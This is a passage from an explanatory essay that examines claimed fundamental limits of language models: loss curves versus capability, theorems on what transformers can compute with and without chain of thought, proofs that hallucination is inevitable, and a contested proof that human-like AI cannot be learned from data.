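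Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. This prediction is hard to test because he doesn't name the capabilities. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Kaplan's case against loss as a measure of ability

Kaplan, whose 2020 paper helped make loss the standard measure of progress, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to Pachocki's proposal to use it as a limit on AI development. His main objection applies equally to anyone who treats slower improvement in loss as slower improvement in ability.

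Loss measures the model as it is after pretraining and so misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
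| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores for three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates a minimum for its capability but not a maximum.

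He also objects that a developer could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it competes with OpenAI and would be subject to any such cap. But the comparison in the table uses OpenAI's own losses, and independent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with published weights. Among models with the same loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models.

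The gap between loss and ability also weakens optimistic forecasts. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in the capability indexes to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays flat, or loss can fall while scores stay flat. Until someone confirms this, a steep fall in loss is weak evidence of an equally steep rise in what models can do.

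### Was deep learning hitting a wall?

Gary Marcus wrote in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that deep learning might already be near the point of diminishing returns.

This forecast came early, but as a claim about pretraining it was better than many of his opponents admitted. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was a clear improvement. After that, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recounts that the one big attempt to scale further was GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much computation as its predecessor, and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, compared with the roughly 0.81 expected from Kaplan's 2020 exponent. In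 January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining was hitting a wall.

Marcus was wrong if he meant that progress would stop. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

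Pretraining also did not hit a wall in the strict sense, because its loss began to fall again in 2026. The flat years before that had at least two possible causes. Larger runs may have brought little improvement, as GPT-4.5 suggests, or there may have been too few of them, as OpenAI's trouble in scaling up suggests. Outsiders can't easily tell these causes apart, so a few disappointing years can't establish that scaling has stopped working.

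The newer methods also have diminishing returns. On the charts OpenAI published with o1, a hundredfold increase in the computation used to answer raised the score on a hard school mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take about ten thousand times as much training computation. A company that starts with a small amount can manage an increase that large, but it can't repeat it many times. Marcus could fairly make the same prediction about reinforcement learning that he made about pretraining. To make it testable, he would have to say at what cost and by what date the gains will end.

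### How to recognise a resource limit

A model that is short of a resource usually improves gradually as it gets more. In the o1 charts, each doubling of computation added several points, with no sudden stop in the range tested. By contrast, a single-layer perceptron still cannot compute whether its two inputs differ, even with a thousand times the training data.

Steady gains also cost money, and anyone can compare that cost with the value of the result. Running ten thousand agents for 88 hours may be worth it to solve the Navier–Stokes problem but not to prepare a tax return. Someone who says that models can't do a task, but would agree that ten times the budget would get them halfway there, is making a claim about cost.

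The most telling sign that these limits can be worked around is that developers substitute one input for another. OpenAI made up for weak pretraining with reinforcement learning, and better training let GPT-5.2 do without the 38 million tokens of reasoning that o4-mini used. Forecasts that a resource will run out tend to fail because they assume the method won't change. Villalobos and colleagues recognised this when they discussed synthetic data as a way around their own deadline.

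Steady gains can still hide another kind of limit. Suppose larger models can multiply longer numbers without intermediate steps, but every model fails beyond some length. On a benchmark of ten-digit numbers, the failures would look like a lack of scale that a bigger model could fix. But no model of fixed size could multiply numbers of every length this way, because a forward pass has a limited number of steps.

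## What the theorems about transformers and hallucination prove

Researchers who study what a transformer can compute in one forward pass often start with parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. The string 1011 contains three 1s, so the answer is odd. A child can do this by reading along the string and switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1. The task is awkward for a transformer, which processes the whole string at once, because changing any single bit changes the answer.

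### Parity in one forward pass

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, studied two versions of attention. With hard attention, each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer) looks only at the position with the highest score. Hahn proved that no transformer of this kind can compute parity for strings of every length. For any such transformer, one can fix the values of a small share of the input bits so that the heads attend to them, working from the lowest layer up. The output then depends on at most a fixed number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some remaining bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the transformer's answer, so the transformer gets one of the two strings wrong.

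Real language models use soft attention, a weighted average over all positions that gives each bit of a long string little weight. Hahn proved that changing one of n bits changes the final output by at most a constant divided by n, so on long strings the transformer's output barely differs between an even count and an odd one. This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy, because an output that always favors the correct answer slightly is still always right. Hahn noted that proving an equally strong limit for soft attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

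Both results are about a fixed transformer and strings that grow without limit. For any maximum length, a large enough transformer can get every string right. Hahn warned that the theorems were not conclusive evidence about practical systems. The theorems matter for language because nested negation ("it is not false that it is not false that...") works like parity. But people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so a model could share this weakness and still use language about as well as people do.

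### Representable but not learnable

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, chose the weights of a small two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity for strings of any length. If k is the number of ones, it works like this:

1. An attention head averages all the bits equally, which gives k divided by the length.
2. At every position i, a small network checks whether i equals k and marks the position where it does.
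3. In the next layer, one head gives more weight to odd-numbered positions and another to even-numbered ones. The difference between them shows whether the mark is at an odd or an even position.

For 1011, k is 3, so the mark lands on position 3 and the answer is odd. The transformer made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits. This is consistent with Hahn's theorems, because the transformer averages over all positions instead of picking one, and its confidence fades as strings get longer, as Hahn predicted. With one simple choice of weights, it assigns a probability of about 0.5000004 to the right answer for a 999-bit string. Chiang and Cholak could make the confidence as high as they liked with layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the numbers in a layer, but only by leaving out the small constant that practical software adds to avoid dividing by zero.

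They then trained a transformer of the same size as their hand-built one to compute parity, but it failed to learn under every setting they tried. When they slightly changed a single weight in the hand-built transformer, the error swung wildly up and down. Because training moves in small steps, it has little chance of finding a solution when the error at nearby weights doesn't indicate where it is.

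Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that this problem is general. If a task's answer depends on nearly every bit, any weights that solve it for long strings are fragile, meaning that a tiny random change to them makes many of the answers wrong. In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, the solutions for parity became more fragile as the strings got longer, while the solutions for an easier task, deciding whether most of the bits are ones, did not.

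Training can still succeed on short strings. In the 39 successful runs that Hahn and Rofin averaged on 25-bit parity, the error dropped suddenly after a long period without progress. Their theorem describes the region around a solution and doesn't show that no training method could reach one. It covers encoders, transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones. It still explains the evidence better as a limit on learnability than an architectural impossibility would, because weights that compute parity exist but the usual training rarely finds them.

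### The circuit class TC⁰

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit that covers all tasks. They compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, each of which checks whether at least, or at most, a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length.

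If each number inside a transformer has only about log n bits for an input of n tokens, a shallow threshold circuit can imitate one layer, because such circuits can do arithmetic on numbers that short. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth. Everything the transformer can compute in one pass is therefore in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical model uses.

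Parity is in TC⁰ too. For eight bits, a circuit can use eight gates, which check for at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to eight. A final gate adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. If the string has five ones, the first five gates output 1, and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of ones is odd. Hahn and Rofin point out that TC⁰ therefore can't explain why transformers struggle with parity.

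The theorem does rule out problems outside TC⁰. One likely example is Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of simple if-then rules and facts is free of contradiction. Solving it seems to require working through long chains of rules one step at a time, which a circuit of fixed depth can't do. Horn satisfiability is outside TC⁰ only if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some power of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

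Merrill and Sabharwal add that the limit applies only to large enough inputs and exact solutions, so a practical model might solve every case its users care about. They also say that their setup excludes transformers that read their own earlier output. A chatbot reads its own output from the second token onwards, so the theorem covers each forward pass but not the whole answer.

### What a chain of thought adds

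Parity is easy to compute with a written running total. For the string 10110101, you start by writing 0. You then compare each bit in turn with the last number you wrote, and write 0 if they are the same or 1 if they differ.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

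The last number is 1, so the string has an odd number of ones. Each step uses only two bits, the new one and the previous total, and a network with one hidden layer can easily tell whether they differ. The model must still read the right bit at each step, and a mistake at any step makes the final answer wrong unless another mistake cancels it. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write such running totals, its solutions stayed robust even for strings of about 300 bits.

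Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of thought adds in general in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). The answer depends on how fast the chain may grow with the length n of the input:

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n steps | Only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
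| About n steps | Every task that, like parity, requires tracking a fixed number of states, and some harder ones |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a computer program can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits the result about P to the same pair. For chains without a limit, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proof, in which the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with an endless tape for memory. The transformer writes down the machine's state and the tape's contents, reads them back, and works out the machine's next step.

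Enthusiasts can misuse these theorems as easily as critics can misuse the ones about single passes. The theorems about chains show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that this doesn't mean a transformer can learn to use its intermediate steps well. The transformers in these theorems also become more precise as their chains grow. In the definitions of *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the combined length of input and chain. A real model has fixed precision and a limited context window, the amount of text it can read at once, so it can't imitate every Turing machine, just as a laptop can't because its memory is finite.

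### Sikka and Sikka's ceiling

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that language models and the agents built on them can't carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity. Their argument is:

1. To process N tokens, each represented by d numbers, a language model performs about N² × d operations, whatever the tokens say.
2. By the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, some problems need more operations than that.
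3. Therefore a model or agent that someone gives such a problem will "unavoidably hallucinate".

The paper counts even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task. Its theorem covers any task of complexity n³ or more whose size n is smaller than the length of the prompt.

The time hierarchy theorem is correct, and a forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation on a prompt of a given length. But the theorem only shows that some problems need more time. Neither it nor the Sikkas' examples show that a particular task is one of them. One of their examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the schoolbook method. Two 100 × 100 matrices have 20,000 entries, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens. A forward pass over N tokens takes at least N² operations, which is 400 million here, while the schoolbook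 method needs only a million multiplications.

The paper's formula, N² × d, also gives too low a count for short prompts. In the paper's measurement, a version of Meta's Llama model used 109 billion operations to process 17 tokens. For that model d is 3,072, so the formula gives less than a million. It leaves out most of the operations, which come from multiplying each token's numbers by the model's three billion weights.

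Another example is the claim that a model can't work out how many strings of length k can be made from n tokens, because listing them all takes too long. But the answer is nᵏ, which can be calculated without listing the strings. With two tokens and a length of 30, a complete list would have over a billion lines, but calculating the count takes only 30 doublings.

They also argue that agents can't check each other's work, since confirming the shortest route through 20 cities would mean comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. This number assumes that an agent can't use a faster method. A method published in 1962 finds the shortest route in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. Agents can also check each other's proofs with the proof checker Lean.

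The biggest gap in the argument is that N² × d describes the work behind one new token, and a reasoning model may write 50,000 tokens before it answers. The Sikkas respond that they don't believe reasoning models escape the limit, though they leave a rigorous analysis for later. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity. That is true, but many limited steps can add up to a long computation, as the parity table shows, and with enough of them a transformer can in principle solve every problem in P. Their other reason is that real models can't write enough tokens for many complex tasks. This is sometimes right, but it is a resource limit that depends on the task and the budget.

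A model can get around the limit with less computation by calling a program. It can write a few lines of code to find the shortest route, and the computer then does the 400 million steps. The Sikkas accept that composite systems are a promising remedy and that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities".

Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* argues that popular accounts of such papers drop the authors' caveats and turn a narrow theorem into a claim about all AI. That complaint is fair about the headlines, but the Sikkas' paper is partly responsible here, because its theorem explicitly includes agents, and most agents write many tokens and call programs.

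### Hallucination by definition

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or made up as if it were true, such as a court case that never happened. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines the term more formally, for use in a proof. It assumes a truth function that gives the one correct answer to every possible question. Under this definition, a model hallucinates if, however long it is trained, there is always at least one question, out of infinitely many, on which it disagrees with the truth function.

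Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument from the nineteenth century. Suppose there are three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

To fill in the bottom row, Xu and colleagues go down the diagonal and reverse each answer in bold. The truth then differs from model A's answer on question 1, model B's on question 2 and model C's on question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models and questions, as long as a program can generate the list. The list can include every model at every stage of its training, so more data or a better architecture doesn't help. To make every model fail infinitely often, they let the truth about each question differ from the answers of all the models listed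 so far, which requires questions with many possible answers.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers only after the models' answers are fixed. It shows that for any list of models, there is some possible set of correct answers that every model gets wrong somewhere. It doesn't show that the actual facts about sharks, court cases or medicines form such a set. The argument applies just as well to any other computer program that answers questions, and Web Directions remarks that a pocket calculator also hallucinates by this definition. It also applies to people if a program could in principle reproduce their answers.

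Xu and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't apply to models with search engines, databases or other sources of information about the truth beyond their training examples. This exemption is narrower than it sounds, because a model with a calculator and a fixed database is still a computer program. The diagonal argument therefore produces a truth that the combination gets wrong, unless the database contains information about that truth. Since the theorem covers such a model both with and without its tools, it can't explain why the tools help so much in practice.

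They say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although under their formal definition "I don't know" is an error whenever it isn't the correct answer. They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover mistakes on questions a model has the computing power to answer. Most of the hallucinations people complain about are of this kind.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

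Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never make a mistake, because people ask some questions far more often than others. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user's next question is one of them is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

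Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can push the chance of an error arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the correct answers are. They assume that the training answers are correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions. Their proof uses a program that memorises the training data. With enough data, the program will have seen nearly every short question, and very long questions are rare.

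The problem is the amount of data required. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, over a hundred trillion times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of public text in tokens. Most of those strings are gibberish, but the proof can't use that fact because it assumes nothing about language. Suzuki and colleagues say they offer the program as a rebuttal, not as a practical method. They conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm. The proof succeeds as a reply to the diagonal argument, but it leaves open whether any feasible amount of data would be enough.

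*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) belongs to a newer line of theory about how often a model must make mistakes. The model's task is to produce new valid strings of an unknown language after seeing examples. If the possible languages can be numbered one by one, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. For larger collections of languages, some error rate may be unavoidable, and the paper ranks collections by the rate they require. A few can't be generated no matter what error rate is allowed. Nobody has shown where the statements people want from a chatbot would fall in this ranking.

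### Errors that training and tests reward

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave a more practical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It has one part about pretraining and another about the tests developers use afterwards.

For pretraining, they compare writing a valid answer with the easier job of recognising one. A model that assigned high probability only to valid answers could also sort valid answers from invalid ones. So if the data don't allow a learner to sort them reliably, a pretrained model will sometimes write invalid ones. Birthdays are an example, because no pattern connects them with people's names. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) summarises an earlier proof by Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) that a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often it is right,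 must hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

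Xu and colleagues' theorem would hold however developers scored their models, but this explanation predicts that better scoring will reduce hallucination, which developers can test. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program could use a database and a calculator to answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate in the ordinary sense, though it wouldn't be very useful.

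Karpowicz's own theorem concerns the conflict between truthfulness and usefulness. He treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each trying to influence the answer. When they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can simultaneously report their knowledge truthfully, avoid unearned confidence, keep every relevant part involved and give the best answer. Karpowicz stresses that the theorem does not prove that every model or every query must fail. The unearned confidence it describes can also accompany a correct answer.

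### Mohsin and colleagues' synthesis

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious attempt to combine these results into a case against scaling. They identify five limits: hallucination, poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and poor coordination of images with text. They argue that these limits follow from the theory of computation, information and learning, so larger models won't remove them.

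Mohsin and colleagues begin their discussion of hallucination with a diagonal argument from Xu and colleagues, but they make a mistake in proving that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. They choose the correct answer to question number k so that it contradicts the answer of model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the construction guarantees only one error for each model. Xu and colleagues' proof is sound, so the theorem still holds. But Mohsin and colleagues conclude from it that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow, because infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare.

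The halting problem gives a better argument than the diagonal one, because it uses facts that nobody invented to defeat the models, and programmers do ask whether their loops will end. Suppose a model said for every program whether it will ever stop, and was wrong about only finitely many. Someone could list those exceptions with the correct answers, and the model plus the list would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. The same limit applies to every other program, not only to language models, and it applies only when the answer has to be yes or no. A model that may also say "I can't tell" can avoid error.

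Their statistical argument is the most relevant to scaling. A model can't infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from a pattern, so it has to see each one. For m yes-or-no facts with random answers, Mohsin and colleagues state that the number of training examples must grow at least in proportion to (m/ε²) log(m/δ), where ε is the accepted error rate and δ is the risk of exceeding it. The factor 1/ε² overstates the number needed if the examples are reliable. If every example is correct and every fact is equally common, a program that memorises them will probably have seen all the facts after about m ln(m/δ) examples, however small ε is. For a million facts and a 1% risk, that is about 18 million examples.

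But real facts are not equally common, and many appear in the training text only once or never. A larger model trained on the same text won't know a birthday that the text doesn't contain. The model could look the birthday up. Mohsin and colleagues list retrieval as one remedy, but they expect it to become less reliable as the model retrieves more documents.

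## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Human behaviour follows patterns, but *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that they are too hard to find. The theorem covers every way of learning from data, including methods nobody has invented yet, so developers couldn't avoid it by replacing the transformer.

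### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. An engineer, Dr. Ingenia, wants to train an AI to behave like a person, using examples of what people do in various situations. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can keep drawing more of them. Ingenia can also use any machine learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. They reason that if the job is infeasible even under these conditions, it must also be infeasible for real engineers, who work with messy text from the internet.

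They call the formal version of the job AI-by-Learning. It represents situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia receives a size limit K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, and has to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D | The distribution that the examples come from, each a situation paired with a human behaviour |
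| s | A situation drawn at random |
| n | The maximum length of a situation, in bits |
| A(s) | The behaviour that the program chooses in situation s |
| B | The set of all possible behaviours |
| B(s) | The behaviours a person might show in situation s |
| ε(n) | The margin by which the program must beat chance |

The fraction |B(s)|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, but it cannot shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed number d. Training only has to produce such a program with probability at least δ(n), which can be just as small.

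The Ingenia theorem of van Rooij and colleagues states that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning here that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n.

### From Perfect-vs-Chance to human-like AI

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by showing that a solution to it would also solve another problem they already know to be hard. They call this a reduction. The known hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

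- **Perfect:** some efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- **Chance:** no program of size at most k predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to say which case holds. With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the extra term in the second case is less than one in 10³⁰, so the choice is effectively between a perfect program and guessing. Yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the cases apart is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. It is therefore intractable under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

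The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a tractable learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take the examples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k.
3. Run the learning method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

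In the perfect case a good program exists, so each run has some probability of finding one. If that probability is only 1%, 460 runs will find one about 99% of the time. In the chance case no program of the permitted size can do noticeably better than guessing, so nothing the method produces will pass the test. A tractable method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, no such method can exist.

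Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but fails rigorous tests. They still think human cognition may be a form of computation, and call human-like AI "possible in principle" but infeasible in practice. Press coverage was blunter, with the Dutch trade publication Computable reporting that van Rooij called human-level AI "onmogelijk" (impossible).

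"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" rejects makeism, its term for the view that researchers can build cognition in a machine and that doing so would explain it. The paper instead recommends using computer science to examine theories, for instance by checking whether a proposed account of reasoning would require more computation than any brain could perform. This advice holds up without the theorem. A machine that matched all of a person's answers might still work quite differently from the person, just as bubble sort and insertion sort put a list in the same order by different steps.

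### One distribution or all of them

Guerzhoy posted a rebuttal in 2024, and *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published the rebuttal in 2026. The objection is to what the reduction assumes about the examples:

1. For the reduction to work, the learning method has to cope with whatever examples a Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies.
2. Those examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, however contrived.
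3. The theorem therefore shows that no tractable method can learn all such distributions.
4. The claim about AI concerns only the distribution of human behaviour, and nothing in the proof shows that this is one of the hard ones.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as "somewhat unnatural" and say it has no special connection to human cognition. That wouldn't matter if they only wanted to show that AI-by-Learning is hard in general, because reductions often pass through artificial problems. But they also say that existing AI systems "necessarily fail to solve the intractable learning problem" and so cannot be human-like. Solving the problem in the theorem's sense requires a method to succeed on every distribution, so a method can fail to solve it and still learn the one distribution its users care about.

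In a rebuttal, Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would make learning to label ImageNet intractable. ImageNet is a collection of over a million photographs, which researchers use to train programs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The proof uses no facts about people, so it applies equally if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels. Yet in 2012 a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton included the right label among its five best guesses about 85% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

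The proof by van Rooij and colleagues does not rely on human cognition being general, since its hard cases have only two possible behaviours, 0 and 1. They also extend their conclusion to perception. Their argument should therefore also apply to labelling photographs, even though that is a narrow task.

### Hard in the worst case

According to the rebuttal, the mistake is like treating an easy instance of a hard class of problems as hard. The shortest-route problem is hard in general, but it is easy if all the towns lie along one straight road, because a driver can go from one end to the other.

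Theorems about intractability usually describe the worst case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) notes that such results lose relevance if the cases people care about are much easier. A forum comment on *paradigms for computation* gives the example of the simplex method, which businesses have used for decades to plan production and transport. The method takes exponentially many steps on some problems that mathematicians have constructed, but it is fast on most of the problems that businesses actually have.

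The theorem also describes only how the difficulty grows as n increases, so it gives no figures for situations of any particular size. Without such figures, it doesn't establish van Rooij and colleagues' claim that situations of real-world complexity would require "an *astronomical* amount of resources". *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly objects that arguments that complexity will keep AI weak ignore constant factors and the possibility of adding resources.

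Language models also provide direct evidence that human conversation is not one of the theorem's hard cases, in which no feasible method can do even slightly better than chance. A random string of 20 letters and spaces is almost always gibberish, so a chatbot that gave a sensible short reply one time in a hundred would beat chance by an enormous factor. Current models give sensible replies far more often than that. On this reading, they meet the theorem's low standard, although Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems do not.

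A defender could reply that the theorem is about large n, and that performance will fall to chance as situations become more complex. Models do make more mistakes with very long prompts, but their answers don't turn into random strings. Human behaviour may still be unlearnable to a much stricter standard, such as matching an expert in every situation. But the theorem gives no separate reason to think so, because its hard cases are ones where even the lowest standard cannot be met.

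### Three obstacles to a repair

A proof about human-like AI would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". If the definition includes everything an efficient program could do, it includes ciphers, which people designed to be unlearnable. Restricting it to the recorded behaviour of actual people leaves a finite list, which a large enough table could store. Complexity theory needs something in between, a description of how people would behave in ever longer situations. Guerzhoy observes that cognitive science is usually not developed enough to supply such descriptions.

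Finding one part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable would avoid the need to define all of it, but according to the rebuttal, a suitable part is difficult to define. It would have to be something people really do, essential to being human-like, and hard to learn from the evidence that people themselves have. Encryption doesn't meet these conditions. People can encrypt with pencil and paper, but they can't work out a well-chosen key from examples, so a machine that can't do so either is no less human-like. A machine that is told the key only has to follow the published instructions. The unlearnable part would also have to make up a large share of behaviour, because the formula measures average success. A program that failed completely in 1% of situations could still do very well overall.

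Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers couldn't get around the theorem by having AI learn one ability at a time. If the parts were tractable to build and to combine, they say, the whole would be tractable too, which would contradict the theorem. The inference is valid, but it assumes the disputed point, that the theorem applies to human cognition as a whole.

The remaining obstacle is the learning method's inductive bias. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs one. Suppose a hidden rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner sees the answers for seven of them. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen, one that gives 0 for the last string and one that gives 1. Every learner is therefore right about the last string half the time, averaged over all 256 possible rules. Brcic and Yampolskiy list such theorems for learning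 and optimisation, along with results showing that some methods have an advantage in certain settings, such as continuous spaces.

In practice, the rules that matter are not a random sample of all possible rules. If the seven answers all match the first bit of the string, a learner that prefers simple rules will predict that the eighth does too, and in a world with many simple regularities it will usually be right. The Ingenia theorem is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem in one respect, because it shows that learning can be infeasible even when a short, efficient program produces all the right answers. But its proof also requires considering many possible rules at once.

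Language models learn some kinds of text more easily than others, and this tendency suits human language at least partly. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on English and on altered versions of it, such as text with the words shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more easily. A proof that language models can't learn human-like behaviour would have to account for this tendency and show that it isn't enough.

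Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human behaviour. A proof about every conceivable learning method must therefore cover a method that ignores the examples and prints that program. If the program fits within the size limit, this method is fast and always succeeds on the human distribution. Engineers can't use it, because nobody knows the program, but its existence means that no single distribution of this kind can be intractable for all methods. A repaired proof would have to specify a class of methods, or a family of human-like distributions that no single method can learn.

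### Replies and what remains

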